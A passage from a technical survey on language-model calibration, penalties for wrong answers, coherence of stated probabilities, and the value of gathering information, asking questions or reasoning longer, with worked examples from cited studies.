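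They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. The expected score from answering is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points at 80% confidence and −0.6 points at 60%.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of scoring can change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 obscure factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

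They also gave these questions to four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, announcing the penalty raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models also abstained more as the announced penalty rose, so they could tell to some extent which answers were doubtful. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering. With a 3-point penalty, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

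Comparing a model's answers with one another revealed more of its uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues report an experiment in which each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. When no penalty was announced, this method lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised its score, calculated with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, from 0.05 to 0.28. A test that counts only right answers would therefore have discouraged this improvement.

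### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning has the same flaw when it rewards only right answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model reason, answer and then state its confidence, q. The reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
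| Right | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | −0.81 |

A model gains nothing by giving an answer it knows is wrong, even though it could then predict the outcome perfectly. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The most probable answer therefore has the highest expected reward. This would not hold with a logarithmic penalty, which is also a proper scoring rule. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

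Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining two paragraphs of evidence. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that much of the uncertainty came from missing facts. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 63% accuracy with an expected calibration error of 0.37. The accuracy and the error add up to 1, so the model's confidence must have been near 100% on almost every answer. The new reward cut the error to 0.03, with 62% accuracy. On mathematics problems, where the information is complete and the difficulty is working out the answer, it cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10.

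These results support the position that models need no separate machinery, with the qualification that training for correctness alone is not enough. Damani and colleagues also trained a second model solely to judge the first one's answers, and the best such judge had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA. A single model trained to report its own confidence did at least as well. Reinforcement learning for correctness alone made calibration worse on six unfamiliar datasets, raising the average error from 0.40 to 0.46. The new reward lowered the average error to 0.21, which is still large enough that answers given with a confidence of 0.8 could be right only about 60% of the time.

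Transfer to new tasks also depends on the training target. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained a 7B model on trivia and tested it on school mathematics. When they rewarded the model for predicting whether each answer was right, its calibration error on the mathematics was 33%, compared with 32% without this training. For a second target, they sampled several answers to each training question, measured how much the answers varied in meaning, and converted this into a probability of error. A model trained to predict that probability had a calibration error of 3% on the mathematics.

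Both trained models ranked their mathematical answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.67. The better target therefore corrected the scale of the confidence scores but did not make the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Variation between answers, like disagreement within an ensemble, also does not reveal mistakes that the model repeats every time.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

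Before a model starts a calculation, it can base its confidence only on the problem and its own ability, but once it has finished, it can also take its work into account. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence before it reasons and again after it answers. During training, the model attempts each problem several times.

Suppose a model succeeds in six of eight attempts at a problem. Its target confidence before reasoning is 0.75 in all eight attempts, because nothing yet distinguishes them. Its target confidence after answering is 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the two failures.

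On 1,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, the 7B model had a calibration error of 0.028 with CALIBER. The error was 0.059 with the best rival method, which used only one confidence estimate, and 0.092 with a simplified version of Damani and colleagues' method, trained in the same way. With a 30B model, CALIBER's lead almost disappeared: its error was 0.022, against 0.023 for the closest rival. However, that rival's AUROC was only 0.51, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, while CALIBER's AUROC was 0.80.

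These calibration figures all use the confidence stated after the answer, so they do not show how accurate the model's confidence was before it reasoned. Finlay and colleagues also used performance on the same 1,000 problems to choose which version of each trained model to report, which probably makes all the methods look a little better than they are.

To test whether matching each confidence to its own target mattered, Finlay and colleagues trained other models with the two targets swapped. The table gives the resulting calibration errors.

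| Test | 7B, matched | 7B, swapped | 30B, matched | 30B, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, like the training data | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.025 | 0.143 |
| TriviaQA | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
| SimpleQA | 0.296 | 0.529 | 0.399 | 0.536 |

The swapped 7B model did slightly better on the mathematics test, so matching the targets does not explain the 52.5% reduction. It helped on every unfamiliar test at both model sizes. Finlay and colleagues suggest that learning to judge a problem before attempting it teaches the model to recognise signs of difficulty that also appear in other subjects, but have not tested this directly.

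The reasoning gave the model some information about its own answers. On the unfamiliar tests, the 7B model's average confidence rose by 5 percentage points between the two reports when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. These changes are small compared with the errors on SimpleQA, where the models were right only about 5% of the time.

It was also hard to train models to judge their ability in advance. When Finlay and colleagues trained everything together from the start, the early confidence collapsed to a few values, because all attempts at a problem share one target and the other rewards varied much more. They had to train the early confidence alone first, for 400 of the 7B model's 500 training steps.

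### Forecasts on open conjectures

All these tests use questions whose answers people already know. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) instead used open research problems. In August 2026 they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 conjectures in geometric analysis (the study of shapes using calculus) that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. It gave a probability of success for each, then worked on them until 1 September. The researchers excluded 13 problems that someone had already solved or that were stated incorrectly.

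The model solved nine of the remaining 87, with proofs or counterexamples checked in Lean. Its average stated chance of success was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 5% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 18% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 38% |
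| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0% |

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time. Answering 0.103 every time would have scored 0.093, but that would have required knowing the success rate in advance. The model often confused reducing a problem with solving it. For the problem it rated at 0.9, it reduced the question to a set of inequalities that it then could not prove.

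Its ranking was better, with an AUROC of 0.714, but this is based on only nine successes. By a standard approximation, its standard error is about 0.1, so a ranking method not much better than chance could have produced this result. The real uncertainty is larger because the solutions were not all independent, as two used the same argument and three others shared a different one.

The way Khaitan and colleagues chose the problems also makes the model look more overconfident than it generally is. Suppose a forecaster has a 0.3 chance of solving any problem, but forecasts 0.5 for a random half of them and 0.1 for the rest. Its forecasts are right on average. If someone keeps only the problems rated 0.5 or more, its average forecast will be 50%, but it will solve only about 30% of them. Asking for exactly 100 problems above the threshold may have added to this effect by leading the model to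 round up, and almost half its forecasts were in the lowest band.

This selection doesn't fully explain why the model's forecasts were too high. If they were calibrated, about 60% of the problems it rated at 0.6 would be solvable, however many others it had left off the list. The study therefore shows that the model's high forecasts were far too high, but not whether it is overconfident about mathematics problems in general. The forecasts also didn't specify a limit on computation, and a longer attempt might have solved more problems.

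More importantly for logical uncertainty, the model forecast how likely it was to settle each conjecture, not how likely the conjecture was to be true. Either a proof or a disproof counted as a solution, so a forecast of 0.8 was compatible with any credence in the conjecture itself. Like many mathematicians, a model could be excellent at judging which conjectures are true and poor at judging which ones it can settle.

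CALIBER does not test credence in mathematical statements either, because the confidence it measures before reasoning is also a forecast of success. A direct test would not need open problems. Researchers could show a model random odd six-digit numbers and ask, before it does any reasoning, how likely each is to be prime. About 15.3% of such numbers are prime, so a model that knew this and did no arithmetic would be calibrated if it always answered 0.153. The share rises to 19.1% after excluding numbers that end in 5, and to 28.7% after also excluding those whose digits add up to a multiple of 3. Researchers could then check every number by computer and use the pattern of answers to see how much arithmetic the model had done internally and whether its credences reflected it.

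### Whether stated probabilities obey the axioms

A tester can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other without knowing the right answers. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Li, He and Li gave two models 160 short texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. For example, a statement might follow from a passage, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not. To be consistent, the two probabilities must sum to 1.

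One of the models was Jev, a commercial system from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. The other was Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, which answered without reasoning first. Li and colleagues measured Qwen's probabilities both by asking it to write them down and by reading the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as the first token of its reply.

| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum |
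|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 |
| Qwen, written | 0.122 | 1.05 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 0.74 |

Qwen leaned towards "no" on both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, according to the first-token measure. This fails Rosa's test for real uncertainty, which requires a credence in a claim to come with a corresponding credence in its negation. The two measures also erred in opposite directions, so it is unclear which number, if either, is Qwen's credence. An engineer who set a safety threshold with one measure and applied it to the other could get very different decisions from the same model.

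Jev's small errors added up when there were more than two options. The probabilities it gave the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, which would expose it to a Dutch book. Its errors were also largest where it was most uncertain. The sum of the two probabilities in a pair was off from 1 by an average of 0.142 when its answer was near 0.5, and by 0.018 when its answer was close to 0 or 1.

Part of this inconsistency may come from sensitivity to wording rather than a failure of logic. Li and colleagues also asked whether "one of the other two labels" applied, which means the same as "this label does not apply". Jev's answers to the two versions differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its sums differed from 1.

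Stronger models seem more coherent. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to almost exactly 1. Potash's results for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 also suggest this. But these tests involve relations that take only a step or two to see, and a model can pass them while ignoring the evidence. For example, a model that gave each of Li and colleagues' three labels a probability of one third, whatever the text, would satisfy every identity they checked.

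## When to gather data, think longer or ask

With a coherent set of credences, the engineer can decide whether to use the part now. But they may be able to inspect the batch, test the formula, run the stress calculation or ask a colleague first. Each of these takes time or other resources and removes only some of the doubt.

### The value of information and of computation

Decision theorists value a question by how much the answer would improve the decision on average. Let V(b) be the expected utility of the best available action for someone with beliefs b. The *value of information* of a question q is

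VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) × V(b_y) − V(b), summed over the possible answers y

Here b_y stands for the beliefs after answer y. A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action.

In 1989 Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied this idea to thinking. *Rational metareasoning*, as researchers call the approach, assigns each possible computation c a *value of computation*. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives it as

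VOC(c) = E[V(b′)] − V(b) − cost(c)

where b′ stands for the beliefs after the computation. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

By the formula, thinking longer can be worthwhile only for a reasoner with logical uncertainty. A coherent reasoner would expect a calculation to use time and compute without teaching it anything.

Suppose that using the machine part gains 100 if it holds and loses 200 if it fails, and that not using it gives 0. The assistant's credence is 0.95 that the batch is sound, 0.9 that the formula applies and 0.8 that the stress is within limits, all independent. The part then holds with probability 0.684, so using it now has an expected value of 0.684 × 100 − 0.316 × 200 = 5.2.

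The calculation has a 0.8 chance of showing that the stress is within limits. If it does, the probability that the part holds rises to 0.855, and using the part is worth 56.5. If it doesn't, the engineer declines to use the part and gets 0. The expected value of calculating first is therefore 0.8 × 56.5 = 45.2, which is 40 more than that of acting now.

| Action before deciding | Doubt it removes | Chance of good news | Value of using the part after good news | Average value | Gain over acting now |
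|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the batch | Empirical | 0.95 | 16 | 15.2 | 10 |
| Test the formula on this alloy | Inductive | 0.9 | 28 | 25.2 | 20 |
| Run the calculation | Logical | 0.8 | 56.5 | 45.2 | 40 |
| All three | All | 0.684 | 100 | 68.4 | 63.2 |

The three separate gains add up to 70, but doing all three checks yields only 63.2. If a part has two problems, either check would prevent the failure, so doing both avoids the same loss only once.

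The engineer can use the total probability to decide whether to act now, but needs the breakdown to decide what to find out. If the assistant's credences in the formula and the stress were swapped, the part would still hold with probability 0.684 and using it would still be worth 5.2. But testing the formula would now add 40 and running the calculation only 20. If the assistant reported just "68%", the engineer couldn't choose between the test and the calculation. Kirchhof and colleagues similarly want language-model agents to explain why they are uncertain and what information would help.

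Costs affect both the choice of checks and their order. Suppose the inspection costs 12, the test 15 and the calculation 1. The inspection gains at most 10, so it is not worth making. The best plan is to run the calculation first and test the formula only if the stress is within limits, which is worth 48.2 on average. Committing to both at the start would be worth 45.2, because the engineer would sometimes test a formula for a part that the calculation rules out.

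The assistant needs to know what would settle each doubt, what that would cost and how many decisions it would affect. It doesn't need to label the doubt "empirical", "inductive" or "logical" to do these sums, though the kind of uncertainty often affects the number of decisions, because a general rule applies to many cases. Suppose the engineer has to decide at once about ten different parts in the same alloy, each with its own batch and loads. One test of the formula then gains 20 for each part, or 200 in total, while an inspection or a calculation still helps with only one part.

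### Why nobody calculates exactly how long to think

Deciding what to think about also takes time. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov et al., 2015) gives the example of a Mars rover that must plan its route as a sandstorm approaches. At each step, the rover can either follow its current plan or keep improving it. In principle, the best choice depends on both the rover's position and the exact state of its planning program.

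Lin and colleagues prove that finding this policy is at most polynomially harder than running the planner to the end. Under this bound, the rover could still spend longer deciding how much to plan than it would take to finish planning. The method in their proof begins by running the planner to completion, which solves the original problem before the rover has decided whether to solve it. If the rover tries to limit the time it spends on this decision, it faces another decision of the same kind, and so on without end. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) concludes that with a good planner, perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, because it reaches the same solution after more computation.

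Practical systems therefore use approximations. The most common is the *single-step assumption*, which values each computation as if it were the last before the system acts. Russell and Wefald used it in a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat a standard search method that used the same evaluation function, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

The assumption can fail badly when no single result would change the decision. Suppose a failed part costs the engineer 1,000 instead of 200. Using the part would be a mistake now, and also after a good result from any single check. Even if the calculation showed that the stress was within limits, using the part would be worth 85.5 − 145 = −59.5. Each check is therefore worth nothing by itself, and a system that values them one at a time would reject the part without running any of them, even though all three together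 are worth 68.4.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that the single-step rule can stop too early but never too late, because whenever the rule recommends a computation, the best policy also continues. It also proves that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If each step costs 1, the engineer who could gain 63.2 from perfect information should take no more than about 63 steps on average.

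A particular run of simulations can last much longer than the average. Suppose a program must choose between a design that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. Success is worth 1,000 dollars, and each simulation of the second design costs 6 dollars. The best policy is to simulate until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average, but there is no maximum, because every two simulations that start from a tie have a 4/9 chance of ending in another tie.

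### Learners that must say "I don't know"

All these calculations rely on the system's own probabilities. The *KWIK* framework (short for "knows what it knows") instead sets a standard that a learner must meet whatever inputs it receives. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define it as follows:

1. An adversary chooses the true rule from a known hypothesis class, and then chooses an input in each round.
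2. The learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know". If it doesn't know, it sees the output, possibly with noise.
3. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction it makes must be within ε of the truth.
4. There must be a limit on how many times it answers "I don't know".

The KWIK standard is useful for agents whose choices determine what data they get. In the paper's example, an agent travels repeatedly through a small road network and has to learn what each road costs. It first takes the middle route, which costs 13, and fits a formula that matches its data perfectly. The formula predicts a cost of 14 for each of the other two routes, so the agent takes the middle route forever, although one of the others costs only 12. A KWIK learner would recognise that its data do not determine the cost of one road on the cheaper route, and the agent could then try that route.

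With a finite hypothesis class H and no noise, the learner can keep every hypothesis that fits the data and make a prediction only when they all agree. Otherwise it says "I don't know" and sees the correct answer, which eliminates at least one hypothesis, so this can happen at most |H| − 1 times. An assistant with twelve candidate formulas would ask for at most eleven tests. Noise increases the number of observations needed. The paper's method needs 738 tosses to estimate a coin's bias to within 0.05 with 95% reliability.

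Some easy problems become impossible in practice when a learner must say "I don't know" rather than risk a mistake, as a KWIK learner must. Suppose a factory has 20 switches, and exactly one combination of settings produces parts that break. A learner that may make one mistake can predict that every part will hold until one breaks, and then it knows which combination is faulty. A KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" 1,048,575 times, once for every safe combination.

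Allowing a learner a few mistakes can greatly reduce the number of questions it asks. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum prove in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that allowing one mistake lowers the limit on questions from |H| − 1 to about √(2|H|). For a million hypotheses, the limit falls from 999,999 to about 1,414, and allowing two mistakes lowers it to 300. In a simpler version of the method, which may need about 2,000 questions, the learner asks whenever at least 1,000 of the million hypotheses disagree with the majority. Otherwise it predicts what the majority predicts, and if that is wrong, fewer than 1,000 hypotheses remain. This trade is good for a spam filter, but not for the factory if the one mistake results in a part that kills someone.

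### Asking which goal the data meant

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 paper by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes using similar methods to learn what people want. The system must notice when its training data leave the right answer open, and ask a person only when necessary. The paper calls this problem *inductive ambiguity identification*.

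An old parable shows when asking a person is more useful than gathering more data. An army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network learned to detect brightness instead. A KWIK ("knows what it knows") learner with one hypothesis about tank type and another about brightness would answer "I don't know" when it saw an American tank in sunshine. A person could then resolve the ambiguity by labeling that one photograph. A thousand more photographs of Soviet tanks in sunshine would not help, because both hypotheses predict the same label for them.

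Taylor and colleagues point out that efficient KWIK algorithms were known only for simple hypothesis classes, such as small finite sets, and that the guarantee holds only if the class contains a correct hypothesis. If nobody had included tank type among the hypotheses, the learner could confidently classify by brightness. In a version of KWIK that relaxes this condition, the number of labels needed may grow exponentially with the number of input features, even for linear rules. Conformal prediction doesn't need the condition, but it allows a fixed share of errors, so it doesn't solve the problem in settings where even one error is too many.

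### When agents ask or search

Language-model agents often follow fixed habits instead. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) report in *Calibrate-Then-Act* that ChatGPT's Deep Research always asked one round of clarifying questions before searching. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes search agents that sometimes stop while more evidence would help and sometimes continue when nothing useful is left. It adds an outside controller that estimates how useful each search result is and tells the agent to stop or search once more.

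In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models apply the formula directly. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, generates possible answers to each candidate question, and estimates how each answer would change those probabilities. It asks the question with the highest value if that value outweighs the burden on the user. In a guessing game where identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing a disease was worth 10, the model kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a rule based only on confidence would have stopped.

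The method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and question penalty. It did worse when the penalty was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in the guessing game, it scored 5.01 at a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. At a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, below the 0 it would have scored by never asking. With accurate probabilities, the formula could not do worse on average than never asking, so the model had probably overestimated how much the answers would help. The researchers supplied the candidate questions, so these results do not show whether a model can generate the right question.

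Ding and colleagues tested whether models would make better choices if they were given explicit probabilities. In their simplest task, one of three boxes holds a prize, and the model can guess immediately or check a box first, which shrinks the prize. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and each check halves the prize, guessing immediately is worth 0.6 of the full prize on average and checking first only 0.45. If each check removes a tenth of the prize instead, checking first is worth 0.86. The small model Qwen3-8B matched the reference policy in 23% of games without the probabilities and 94% with them. Most of this improvement is unsurprising, because the model could not have known where to look without the probabilities.

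A harder test used obscure factual questions, which the model could answer from memory or after a search that reduced its reward. The model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.62, and adjusting it using past results reduced the error to 0.03. Giving the model the corrected confidence raised its average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293. Never searching would have earned 0.226 and always searching 0.213, so most of the improvement over these fixed policies came from letting the model choose when to search.

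Reinforcement learning did not teach the model to account for the penalties on its actions either. In a programming task, the model could test its assumptions about a file's format or run its code immediately. After ordinary training, it always tested first, however small the penalty for running the code. When given estimated probabilities for each format, it varied its approach with the penalties, but its average reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268.

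### How much to reason

To decide whether to reason, a model needs an estimate of how much reasoning would raise its chance of answering correctly. An increase from 0.90 to 0.92 or from 0.02 to 0.04 is a small gain, while an increase from 0.4 to 0.8 is much larger. Finlay and colleagues train a model to state, before reasoning, its confidence that it will succeed with reasoning. To estimate the gain, the model would also need to forecast its success without reasoning.

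Reasoning models often continue for too long. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) stopped six models at different points in their reasoning and measured the accuracy of their answers. Between 41% and 74% of the tokens were redundant by its measure, and final accuracy was 6 to 13 percentage points below the peak. This may overstate the loss, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. Most of the later reasoning left accuracy unchanged. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) also found that models reasoned far beyond the point where a correct answer could first be recovered from their work. But finding that point requires the answer key, which a model doesn't have when deciding whether to stop.

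Researchers have trained models to choose how much to reason. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) trains a model to begin each response with a token that selects no, brief or long reasoning. The model used 76% fewer tokens on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and saved less on harder problems.

Saving tokens is riskier on hard problems. *When2Think* (2026) reports that on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, two earlier methods used fewer tokens but lost 10.0 and 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. Its own method used 27.9% fewer tokens and raised accuracy from 46% to 56%. The result is promising, but the competition had only 30 problems that year, so the improvement amounts to about three more correct answers.

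A model can also stop partway through an attempt. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) proposes that a model abstain as soon as the estimated value of continuing falls below the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.2, a model whose chance of success has dropped to 0.15 should stop. This could save a lot of computation, because wrong attempts tend to be longer than right ones. The paper's theorems assume that the value of continuing is known exactly, but in practice the model has to estimate it.

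Longer reasoning also cannot supply missing facts. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) tested an agent on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants whose questions often require information from websites or files. With the model Phi-4-reasoning, the agent reached its token limit on 164 of the tasks and got 19 right. The same model solved 92% of a set of mathematics problems, which contain all the information needed to solve them.
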